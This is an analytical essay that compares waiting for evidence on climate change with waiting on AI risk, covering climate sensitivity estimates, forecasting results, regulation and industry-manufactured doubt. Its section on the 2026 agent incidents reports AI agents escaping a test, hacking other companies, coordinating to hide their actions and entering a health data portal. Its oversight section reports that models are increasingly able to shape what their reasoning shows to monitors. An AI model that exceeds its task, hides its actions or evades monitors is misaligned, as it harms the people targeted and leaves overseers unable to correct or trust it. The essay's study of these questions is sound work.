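Whether waiting is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance that useful evidence arrives before it is too late to act. Schelling believed in 1980 that people could learn about climate change faster than the problem could develop, and scientists have since had more than forty years to prove him right. People have worried about modern AI for a much shorter time, but enough has happened since 2019 to test some of what both sides expected.

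### Climate sensitivity from 1979 to 2021

Many people who wanted to wait for better climate science were in effect waiting for a better estimate of climate sensitivity, which largely determines how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. The table gives the estimates in the Charney report and in the IPCC's six assessments. Since 2001 the IPCC has called its range "likely", meaning there is at least a two-in-three chance that the true value falls within it.

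| Year | Assessment | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C |
| 1990 | IPCC, first | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 1995 | IPCC, second | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| 2001 | IPCC, third | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| 2007 | IPCC, fourth | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| 2013 | IPCC, fifth | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| 2021 | IPCC, sixth | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

In 2013, after 34 years of research, the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity was 1.5–4.5°C, the same range Charney's group had reached in five days. The IPCC had raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, but returned it to 1.5°C after the surface warmed unusually slowly for some years and calculations based on recent temperatures came out low. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5–4°C, half the width of Charney's.

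Later studies still disagree. In 2023 James Hansen and colleagues estimated climate sensitivity at 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C. In 2024 Vincent Cooper and colleagues put it at 2.9°C, with a two-in-three chance that it lies between 2.4 and 3.5°C. Both groups relied heavily on evidence from the last ice age.

Governments acted before the range narrowed. When they agreed in Paris in 2015 to keep warming well below 2°C, the official range was as wide as it had been in the late 1970s, but the evidence had grown stronger that people were causing the warming and that it was doing harm.

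### Why the range narrowed so slowly

Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker offered a mathematical explanation in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (2007). Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and warming also changes ice and clouds. If these feedbacks supply a fraction f of the final warming W, then

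W = 1.2 + fW, which gives W = 1.2 / (1 − f).

Suppose f is about 0.65, give or take 0.13. Warming is then 3.4°C at the middle value of f, 2.5°C at the low value and 5.5°C at the high value. The same error in f adds about 2°C at the top but subtracts only 0.9°C at the bottom, which is why scientists found high values of warming so hard to rule out.

Roe and Baker concluded that a better understanding of the feedbacks would do little to narrow the range. Alexis Hannart and colleagues answered in 2009 that it would narrow the range almost in proportion, and the formula supports them. Halving the error in f gives a warming range of 2.9 to 4.2°C, less than half as wide as before. So the formula explains the long upper tail, but not why it took so long to estimate f precisely. That was mainly because nobody could work out how clouds respond to warming.

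Kolstad and another economist, David Kelly, studied a different way of learning in *Bayesian Learning, Growth, and Pollution* (1999). The government in their model observes the temperature each year and revises its estimate of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. They calculated that the government would need about 90 years to be reasonably sure of its estimate.

Learning from thermometers is slow because temperatures vary from year to year for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases. If a typical year differs from the trend by 0.1°C, ten years of readings measure the trend to within about 0.1°C per decade either way, and the trend itself is only about 0.2°C per decade. Twenty years of readings reduce the error to about 0.04°C per decade. Even a perfectly measured trend wouldn't be enough to determine climate sensitivity, because the ocean delays some of the warming and particles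 in the air offset some of it. Cutting emissions slows this learning further, since it leaves less warming to measure.

Scientists narrowed the range in much less than 90 years because they used other evidence besides new temperature measurements. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and 24 colleagues combined studies of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and evidence about climates thousands or millions of years ago. A very high or very low sensitivity might fit one of these but was hard to reconcile with all three. Their range was 2.6–3.9°C, and the IPCC drew on their work the following year. Researchers had to seek out most of this evidence, so a government that only waited wouldn't have got it.

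### When research points the wrong way

Research can also lead scientists away from the truth for a while. Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster called this "negative learning" in a 2008 article of that name. One of their examples is the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone. By 1984 it had reduced its estimate to 2% to 4% because chemists had improved their models.

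A government waiting for better science would have found this reassuring. But in 1985 British researchers reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The models had left out chemical reactions on the surface of ice particles in polar clouds.

Climate sensitivity has a similar history. In 1983 Weller's group preferred the lower half of Charney's range because it didn't know how much particles were cooling the planet. In 2013 the IPCC lowered the bottom of its range, then raised it by one degree eight years later. The simple case for waiting depends on the new evidence being right. A government that plans to relax or tighten its policy with each new finding may act on misleading ones, and Oppenheimer, O'Neill and Webster calculated that such mistakes could be very expensive.

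Whether Schelling was right depends on what people needed to learn. Someone who asked in 1990 to wait for good evidence that people were warming the planet had it within about a decade. But the problem developed faster than the learning for anyone who wanted to know climate sensitivity to within 1.5°C. They had to wait until 2021, and by then carbon dioxide had risen from 334 parts per million in Charney's day to about 416.

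### Predictions about AI since 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs, but withheld the full version, fearing people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It published larger and larger versions over the next nine months and released the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Waiting made sense here because the delay was short and did little harm, and OpenAI knew what evidence to look for.

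Evidence since then has mostly contradicted people who expected AI to stop improving. Alexander reviews several of Steven Pinker's doubts. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI systems couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening had also been alive in the afternoon. He doubted that they would improve exponentially, but the length of task they can complete has grown exponentially since.

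Alexander is Pinker's opponent and chose the examples, some of which were passing remarks. The 2022 forecasting tournament is a fairer test, because 169 experts and superforecasters gave numerical forecasts in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to come due. Language models reached scores on three standard tests that the experts had given a probability of between 21% and 44%, and the superforecasters between 7% and 20%. AI also reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

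The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. They also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air by a factor of at least thirty. So their underestimation of AI wasn't part of a general tendency to underestimate technology.

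Three years of results did a good deal to settle how fast AI was improving, but almost nothing to settle whether it would kill everyone. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks. The people who forecast best didn't agree about extinction, so everyone else couldn't simply defer to them.

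No one's prediction of extinction has come true either. The scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. As Pinker pointed out in November 2026, its forecasters had considered 2027 the most likely single year, and 2027 was then about six weeks away. But they also gave later median dates, and in the scenario AI doesn't kill everyone until the middle of 2030, so the forecast hasn't failed yet.

A year without disaster is weak evidence against a forecast like Hubinger's. If someone gives extinction a 10% chance within a decade, spread evenly over the ten years, then after one safe year they should still give it about a 9% chance over the remaining nine years. Pinker can fairly ask what would change such a person's mind before 2036, and the best answer is an earlier, smaller event that the two sides forecast differently.

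### The agent incidents of 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into the website of Hugging Face, a technology company. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts what followed. Anthropic reported four cases in which its own agents had hacked other companies, and Meta reported one. In August, independent researchers whom OpenAI had asked to investigate found that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. The agents had coordinated and tried to hide their actions, but left tens of thousands of messages recording them.

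The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, also had an incident. During a test of hacking ability, its AI agents went beyond their task by taking sustained action against real people. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the incident was "one of several across the sector". Then in September the Australian prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a data portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The government said it had no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's health records.

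Anyone who wants to wait for evidence about extinction needs a warning incident first, meaning a limited harm or near miss that shows a larger danger before it arrives. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, thinks the attack was such an incident. She wrote that, compared with earlier hacks, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also doubted that people would get another warning this clear before it was too late, because later agents could cover their tracks better and companies could play down what had happened.

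Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, sees the Medicare breach as a mundane security failure. He thinks AI companies' preoccupation with superintelligence makes such failures more likely. If you define superintelligence as an AI that can get past any security control, then security can't help against it, and the only protection left is training the AI not to want to do harm. Korman thinks people who reason like this neglect the ordinary controls that would stop the agents we have now.

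The AI Security Institute's response partly supports Korman's view. The institute had given its agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. After the incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted that access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. These are measures you would expect after any serious breach, and they did not require solving the problem of controlling a superintelligence first. By October the institute could resume most of its testing.

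Korman's explanation, bad security, accounts for how the agents got into other people's systems, but not for why they attacked real targets when nobody had told them to, or why so many of them cooperated in hiding it. Companies should fix the security problems and also investigate why the agents behaved this way.

The incidents were far less serious than extinction. People discovered what the agents had done, reconstructed it from the agents' messages, and changed the tests. Agents that go too far in a hacking exercise may just be pursuing the exercise too hard, which would be a fault in their training rather than a plan to seize power. Cotra's 50% is an impression, and nobody can measure how close an event is to a takeover when no takeover has ever happened.

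How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on how surprising they would be if there were no larger danger. Suppose you gave AI a 5% chance of eventually killing everyone, and you think incidents like these were twice as likely to happen by 2026 if the danger is real as if it isn't. Your estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If you think careless testing of capable agents would have caused them either way, it should stay at 5%. So two reasonable people can accept every fact about the incidents and still disagree about the danger almost as much as before. Even so, it is now harder to argue that agents act against their operators' wishes only in scenarios that researchers invent.

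### An attempt to settle the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to find out what evidence would bring the two sides together. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week study of skeptics and worried participants in 2023. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts suggested by the effective altruism community and by Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, so neither group was a random sample.

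The two sides hardly converged. The median worried participant's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the median skeptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion had little to do with even this small change, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out.

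The median skeptic put in 80 hours of work and the median worried participant 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case doesn't seem to explain the failure. The groups differed in what persuaded them. The worried participants were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The skeptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

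The institute also asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would report that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the two sides by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

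A figure as low as 5% is plausible even for such dramatic news. Suppose a skeptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and sees a 20% chance of some alarming discovery by 2030. The discovery might raise their estimate to 3.4%, and its absence might lower it to 0.4%. Weighted by likelihood, the two estimates still average 1%. The alarming result would more than triple the skeptic's estimate but leave it far below 25%, so evidence can matter a great deal to each person without producing agreement.

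The two groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant gave 2045 as the year when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median skeptic gave 2450.

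This suggests many skeptics disagree with the worried experts less about the danger than about how much time there is to learn about it. Even the slow learning in Kelly and Kolstad's model would be quick enough if AI won't displace us until 2450, but the 42 years it took to narrow Charney's range would be too long if AI will do so in 2045. There is some reason to doubt the skeptics' long timetable, because superforecasters expected AI to win a mathematics medal ten years later than it did.

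The agent incidents of 2026 are close to the demonstrations the 11 skeptics had asked for, but it is hard to know how much the incidents would have changed their minds. The skeptics might reasonably say that they had asked about AI seeking power for harmful purposes, and that agents going too far in a hacking test don't count.

### Oversight is getting harder

Thermometers stay accurate as the planet warms. If they became less accurate, it would have been foolish to wait for more readings to settle anything. AI researchers may have that problem, because some of their best evidence comes from watching what AI systems do, and more capable systems may be harder to watch.

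Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads an agent's actions, or the "chain of thought" in which it reasons in words, and tries to block anything harmful before it happens. This works only if the agent's reasoning and actions reveal what it is doing or planning. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that the conditions for monitoring were likely to weaken unless people acted to preserve them. That December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on the institute's tests of new models since May. Many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

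AI models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor has less to read. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to.

A model that can solve a problem without visible reasoning may just be better at solving problems, so this evidence does not prove that models are hiding anything. But it does weaken the third premise of the argument for waiting, that waiting will bring better evidence. If the worried experts are right, researchers will have more dangerous behaviour to study as models improve, but they may also find it harder to detect. A period with few reports of such behaviour could then mean either that models had become safer or that researchers were missing it, and those who want to wait would need some way to tell which.

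The trend isn't inevitable, either. Taylor and colleagues measured it only in recent models, and developers can choose to train models whose reasoning is easier to follow, though those models may perform somewhat worse. If governments or companies want this kind of evidence in five years, they may have to act now to preserve it.

### The evidence dilemma

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in January 2025, explained why the dilemma between acting too early and waiting too long is especially hard for AI. Abilities can improve in sudden jumps, so there may be little time between the first good evidence of a danger and the danger itself. The report mentioned that companies and governments were trying to cope by setting up early warning systems, in which new evidence of a risk automatically triggers a specific precaution, and by requiring developers to provide evidence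 of safety before they release a model.

Both ideas depend on someone collecting the evidence, and Casper and colleagues argue that much of it won't appear on its own. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI search assistant that sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on its cause. The chatbot couldn't hurt anyone, but a full account might have helped other developers avoid the same fault in systems that could. Microsoft had no obligation to write one and would have gained little from the publicity.

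Companies may even have a reason not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote a guide from the legal website FindLaw warning that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design fault may give an opposing lawyer something to use in court. If a company faces less legal risk when nobody writes a danger down, the public record will look more reassuring than it should. Easily measured harms will also attract more research than harms that depend on how a whole society responds. A technology can also look safe for a long time before it fails. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before the flight that killed its crew.

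The incidents of 2026 support some of this. The agent entered the Medicare portal on June 18, but OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. For those twelve weeks, the evidence existed but the government that needed it didn't have it. However, OpenAI did invite outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they found that it had been far larger than anyone suspected. If the company had relied on its first account, people would have drawn the wrong lesson.

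### Fifteen ways to get the evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for regulation, and none of them requires a government to decide first how dangerous AI is. Governments would set up institutes to study the risks. Developers would register their most advanced models, including those they use only internally. They would document what each model is for, how they protect it, and whether they can shut it down, as well as how much computing power they have. They would assess the risks themselves, let independent experts do so too, and explain how they plan to reduce them. After releasing a model, they would monitor its effects and report serious incidents.

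Other goals are meant to keep companies honest in what they document. Regulators would see all of the documents, and the public would see an edited version. Whistleblowers would have legal protection. Courts could compare a company's precautions with those of its competitors, so a developer that did much less than the others would have trouble defending itself after an accident. Casper and colleagues expect companies to behave more carefully if they know other people will read what they write. The last goal, labeling AI-generated content, would help investigators trace its source.

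They first consider the objection that the rules would be a burden, and answer that the leading companies have already promised to do several of the most demanding things on the list. That is true of the largest companies, but a smaller one might find it harder to pay for an outside audit, so it matters which models the rules cover. The second objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. They reply that this would happen only if people concluded from it that stricter rules were necessary, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from knowing what it is using. This is a strong reply to anyone who says they oppose stricter rules only because the evidence is missing.

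A better objection is that the 15 kinds of document may not reveal what people most want to know, which is the chance of extinction. AI has no equivalent of climate sensitivity for them to help estimate, so a regulator could read every risk assessment and still not know whether 1% or 10% was the better estimate. The documents would be more useful for detecting changes, such as agents beginning to evade their monitors, than for calculating that chance.

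Some of the researchers who had called for "science- and evidence-based" policy in 2024 were cautious about strict rules, and Casper and colleagues complained that the group's first proposals were too vague to act on. By 2025 the group was more specific, asking governments to encourage testing before models are released, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and track the harm that models do in use. It also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, because testing a model's safeguards often breaks the company's terms of service, and the company could then ban or sue them.

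The group also recommended plans that specify in advance what governments will do if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about whether the evidence will appear can still agree on a plan, and a skeptic who is confident that it won't gives up very little by agreeing. Such a plan would make it harder to keep asking for more research after the promised results arrive, as the Global Climate Coalition did after 1995.

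### What the law requires in 2026

Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that the European Union had fully adopted nine of their 15 goals. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, which was to have a government institute. None of the seven had adopted the comparison of documents in court.

Several of these measures are now in force. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, test their models, assess the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate the models itself and fine companies that don't comply. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to assess the risks of their largest models. China requires developers to register models and label AI-generated content.

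Britain still relies on AI developers to cooperate. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute acknowledged in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that some risks now appeared during development, before release. But the institute said it wasn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. It hopes to work out good practice with them, which could later become formal standards. This may well produce better standards than a hurried law would, but in the meantime a company that finds something embarrassing can decide for itself whether to share it.

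In the United States, the main measure for gathering evidence is California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Large developers must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes losing control of a model if someone dies or is hurt, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into a government website, injures nobody and doesn't deceive its developer could fall outside both categories. A legislature that wants evidence in time has to require reports of incidents that injure nobody.

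## Does it matter who makes the argument?

An argument for delay can be sound even if the person making it profits from delay. That profit does matter when deciding whether to trust the person's report of the evidence. AI companies control much of the evidence about AI, so the public has to decide how far to believe people who profit from AI. Oil companies posed the same problem in the climate debate.

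Anyone can check whether the four premises of the argument for waiting support its conclusion, even if an oil executive wrote them down. But an executive who says that the harm is uncertain is also reporting on evidence, some of which the listener may never have seen, so his motives matter. Similarly, a used-car dealer is right that good brakes matter on steep roads, whatever his motives, but his motives matter when he says that this car has good brakes, at least until a mechanic has looked.

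How much a claim should change your mind depends on whether the speaker would have made it even if it were false. Suppose you think a product is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Its maker would call it safe 99 times in 100 if it were safe, and 90 times in 100 if it were dangerous. The maker's assurance that it is safe should lower your estimate of the danger only from 50% to about 48%. If the maker admits that it is dangerous, your estimate should rise to about 91%, because companies rarely say that about a safe product.

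### What Exxon predicted and what it told the public

Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that people who gain from delay exaggerate on purpose. To show that a company manufactured doubt, you need to know what its own experts thought as well as what it said, and Exxon left records of both. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) covers 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists. Twelve of these, dated between 1977 and 2003, contained 16 projections of future temperature. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections and took the other four from outside research.

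They tested the projections in the same two ways that Hausfather and colleagues had tested academic ones. When they compared projected warming with measured warming, ten of the 16 projections agreed, two were too high and four were too low. When they allowed for the actual rise in greenhouse gases, 12 of the 16 agreed. Counting each graph or table once, instead of counting its high and low scenarios separately, gives ten out of 12 and nine out of 12. The share of accurate projections is therefore between 63% and 83%, depending on the method.

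The projections by the company's scientists averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, and 18 academic and government projections averaged 0.19°C. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming no warming. The company's projections averaged 67%, compared with 69% for the independent ones. James Hansen's three scenarios from 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

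According to a 1988 Exxon memo, the company's public position was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The table compares some of the scientists' results with later public statements.

| Subject | What company scientists had calculated | What the company said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people are warming the planet | All the projections included human-caused warming | 2005: Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said "the science is not there" to tell |
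| When the warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years | 2004: uncertainties still limited "objective, quantitative determinations" of the human role |
| What different levels of carbon dioxide would do | 1982: 600 parts per million would bring 1.3°C more warming than 450 | 2015: Rex Tillerson, Raymond's successor, said "the models simply are not that good" |

In 1982 nobody at Exxon could have known that the projections would prove accurate. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, so the company was not keeping a discovery secret. The evidence supports Supran and colleagues' claim that Exxon's scientists knew as much as scientists elsewhere, which is a more modest claim than the campaign slogan "Exxon knew" suggests. Two of the three researchers, Supran and Oreskes, have given expert help in some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns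 for investors to sell their shares. Their involvement is a reason to check their calculations, which other researchers can do because the company documents are public.

According to *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, ExxonMobil replied that its understanding of climate science had developed along with that of other scientists. This is a reasonable defence of what it said in the 1980s, but not of what it said in 2004 or 2005. By then the IPCC had attributed most of the recent warming to greenhouse gases, and the company's public statements did not reflect this.

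The documents undermine the company's report that the evidence couldn't show whether people were warming the planet. Voters who relied on that report were judging the first premise, that the harm is uncertain, with the wrong information. But none of this refutes the argument for waiting. Thomas Schelling accepted much the same science in 1980 and still thought there was time to learn more.

### The 1995 primer

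The Global Climate Coalition is an even clearer example, because its members edited the doubt into a single document. Climate Files' *1995 Global Climate Coalition Draft Climate Change Science Primer* describes a December 1995 draft by Lenny Bernstein, a scientist at Mobil. Bernstein wrote that the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect, and for the possible impact of human emissions on the climate, was "well established and cannot be denied". He also reviewed the theories of dissenting scientists, including Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen, and found no convincing case in them against the standard explanation. The coalition cited both men in its year-end bulletin that same month.

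Coalition members removed the passages about what scientists agreed on and the last five pages, where Bernstein had answered the dissenters. According to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Voice of Industry*, the version the coalition's science committee approved called claims of a significant human impact so far "unsubstantiated".

A careful reader could accept both versions, because the greenhouse effect can be well established while its effect on temperature so far is still hard to measure. Bernstein's draft also discussed the remaining uncertainties. The final version misled people mainly through what it left out. This makes manufactured doubt hard to recognise from outside, since someone can check every sentence in a document and still get a false picture of the evidence. The primer became public only because of lawsuits over car emissions.

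In testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Supran quoted a blunter plan from 1991, in which coal and electricity companies aimed to "Reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Frank Luntz gave Republicans similar advice a decade later. Supran also quoted a 1989 Exxon memo that recommended more emphasis on "costs/political realities". The industry was therefore preparing to argue the second premise, that action is costly, as well as the first. But cutting emissions does cost money, and an economist can be right to say so even though Exxon found the point useful.

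### Are AI skeptics doing the same thing?

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, warned that doubt about superintelligence could become a political tool. He distinguished skeptics who want to understand the question better from those who want some other result, such as avoiding regulation. Tobacco companies had already used doubt to avoid regulation, and Baum saw reasons AI companies might do the same. Some of the world's richest firms were developing the technology. They could easily find sincere skeptics to quote, and since nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, the doubt could last a long time.

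Baum took no position on whether the skeptics were right, and he found little sign of a campaign. The skeptics weren't buying advertisements, and they mostly weren't attacking the researchers who disagreed with them. A survey of 45 projects that aimed to build AI with general intelligence had found only two that dismissed concerns about the risks. Baum pointed out that this might not rule out a campaign, because ExxonMobil's scientists had also accepted the climate science while its publicists questioned it.

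Baum did find some hints of other motives. Academics who work on AI might play down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding before when its researchers promised too much. In Britain, for example, a critical report in 1973 led a research council to cut its support. This motive must be weaker now that AI attracts so much money. Baum also mentioned Steven Pinker, a senior scholar from another field whose skepticism fits his larger story about human progress, and whom some observers had compared to climate skeptics. But Baum had no evidence of Pinker's motives, and many people honestly hold views that fit a larger story.

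The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) made the comparison with climate more forcefully in *AI Risk Skepticism*, arguing that denial of climate change had caused dangerous delays and that denial of AI risk could do the same, with less time to recover. He compared a sudden arrival of superintelligence to a climate that warmed by 100 degrees in a week. He thought people whose careers and stock options depend on AI would struggle to accept that it might be unsafe, and quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make someone understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it.

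Sinclair's remark also applies to people who are paid to work on AI risk. Researchers at safety organisations would lose their jobs if everyone decided there was no danger, and their careers and friendships are tied to the subject. Dismissing everyone with a financial interest would exclude almost everyone on both sides.

The AI risk skeptics are also a poor match for Exxon. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call the claims of an imminent AI apocalypse spurious, but they take climate change seriously and consider AI companies' reckless expansion a bigger threat than rogue machines. The industry gains little from skeptics who want it to grow more slowly. The computer scientist Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, writes of superintelligence, "We have no idea how to create such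 machines." He may be underestimating how far AI systems can help to design their successors, but other researchers can debate this with him without knowing who pays him.

Some skeptics have money at stake. Alexander values Yann LeCun's AI company at $3 billion. Jensen Huang, who calls the risks overblown, is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips. Huang would probably say this whether the risks were large or small, so his reassurance is weak evidence that they are small, but people would still have to answer any argument he offered.

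### Are the companies' own warnings marketing?

Exxon played down a danger that its scientists took seriously, whereas the leading AI companies draw attention to one. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down would be worth it. If companies admit danger as rarely as in the example of the product and its maker, people should take these admissions very seriously.

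Many critics distrust the AI industry's warnings about its own technology. The technology writer Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, blames some of the warnings on engineers who have read too much science fiction. He attributes the rest to executives who want their software to seem more capable than it is and hope to frighten lawmakers into passing rules that the companies get to write. If he is right, the companies would issue the same warnings about a harmless product, so the warnings are not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

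AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a similar case from European politics. Government documents, such as one from the European Commission in 2021, listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of an open letter on extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the same speech she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and a few months later she pushed to weaken Europe's rules. This shows that a politician can talk about extinction and still go easy on the industry, but not that the talk caused the leniency. Someone who believed the letter would have had more reason to want strict rules.

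In an October 2026 essay, Alexander divides these charges into hype for the product, distraction from present harms, and an attempt to get rules that shut out competitors. He rejects all three. He points to worried researchers outside the companies and to people who gave up jobs or money to speak. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

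Alexander also shows that some executives were worried before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long debate about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. He didn't work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he hoped competing organisations would cooperate on safety. Alexander adds that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb" as business strategy. Share prices fell after Amodei's essay because slower development could mean fewer orders for chips and data centres, which somewhat supports Alexander's point.

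This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell a product, but weaker evidence about how his company and others use those fears now, because a sincere belief can also be good for business. Alexander himself tells a story that shows how mixed a company's motives can be. Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired to advise OpenAI, proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid a dangerous race. As Hedley remembered it, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

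The companies' lobbying is a better guide to what they want from governments. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models, which fits the charge that large companies want rules to keep competitors out. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which applied only to very expensive models and so spared most small companies. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In 2025 Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI laws.

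This record better fits Bode's suspicion that many companies like regulation in general but dislike the particular rules that would bind them. It doesn't support the idea that the whole industry wants heavy regulation as protection from rivals. OpenAI objected that SB 1047 would hold back innovation and that the subject should be left to the federal government, so it could oppose the bill without denying that AI might be dangerous. In this respect, the AI companies resemble the oil companies that decided to talk more about costs.

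AI companies also have the means to manufacture doubt if they ever want to, since they decide what to test and what to publish. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which shows how little outsiders may know in the meantime. No AI company is known to have deleted a section on extinction risk from a report the way the Global Climate Coalition deleted Bernstein's pages. But the coalition's edits stayed secret for years, so the lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring.

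Sincerity is also limited as evidence, because someone who gives up $2 million to warn the public plainly believes the warning but may still be mistaken.

### President Trump and the "Global Warming Scam"

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he wrote six social media posts about it and called it "even wilder" than the "Global Warming Scam" and the investigation of his campaign's links to Russia. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

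When Trump called the danger a hoax, he also accused the people warning about it of making it up. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, recounts that Trump's adviser David Sacks had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts had suggested it was a coordinated operation linked to the coming elections. Some worried researchers do get money from the same few donors, and people may fairly ask how that affects their work, but this doesn't show whether AI agents will escape human control.

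Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. It is a good question, but it weakens his own case, because one obvious answer is that they believe what they are saying. Anyone who thinks instead that they expect to benefit from the rules has to give up the claim that the rules would ruin them.

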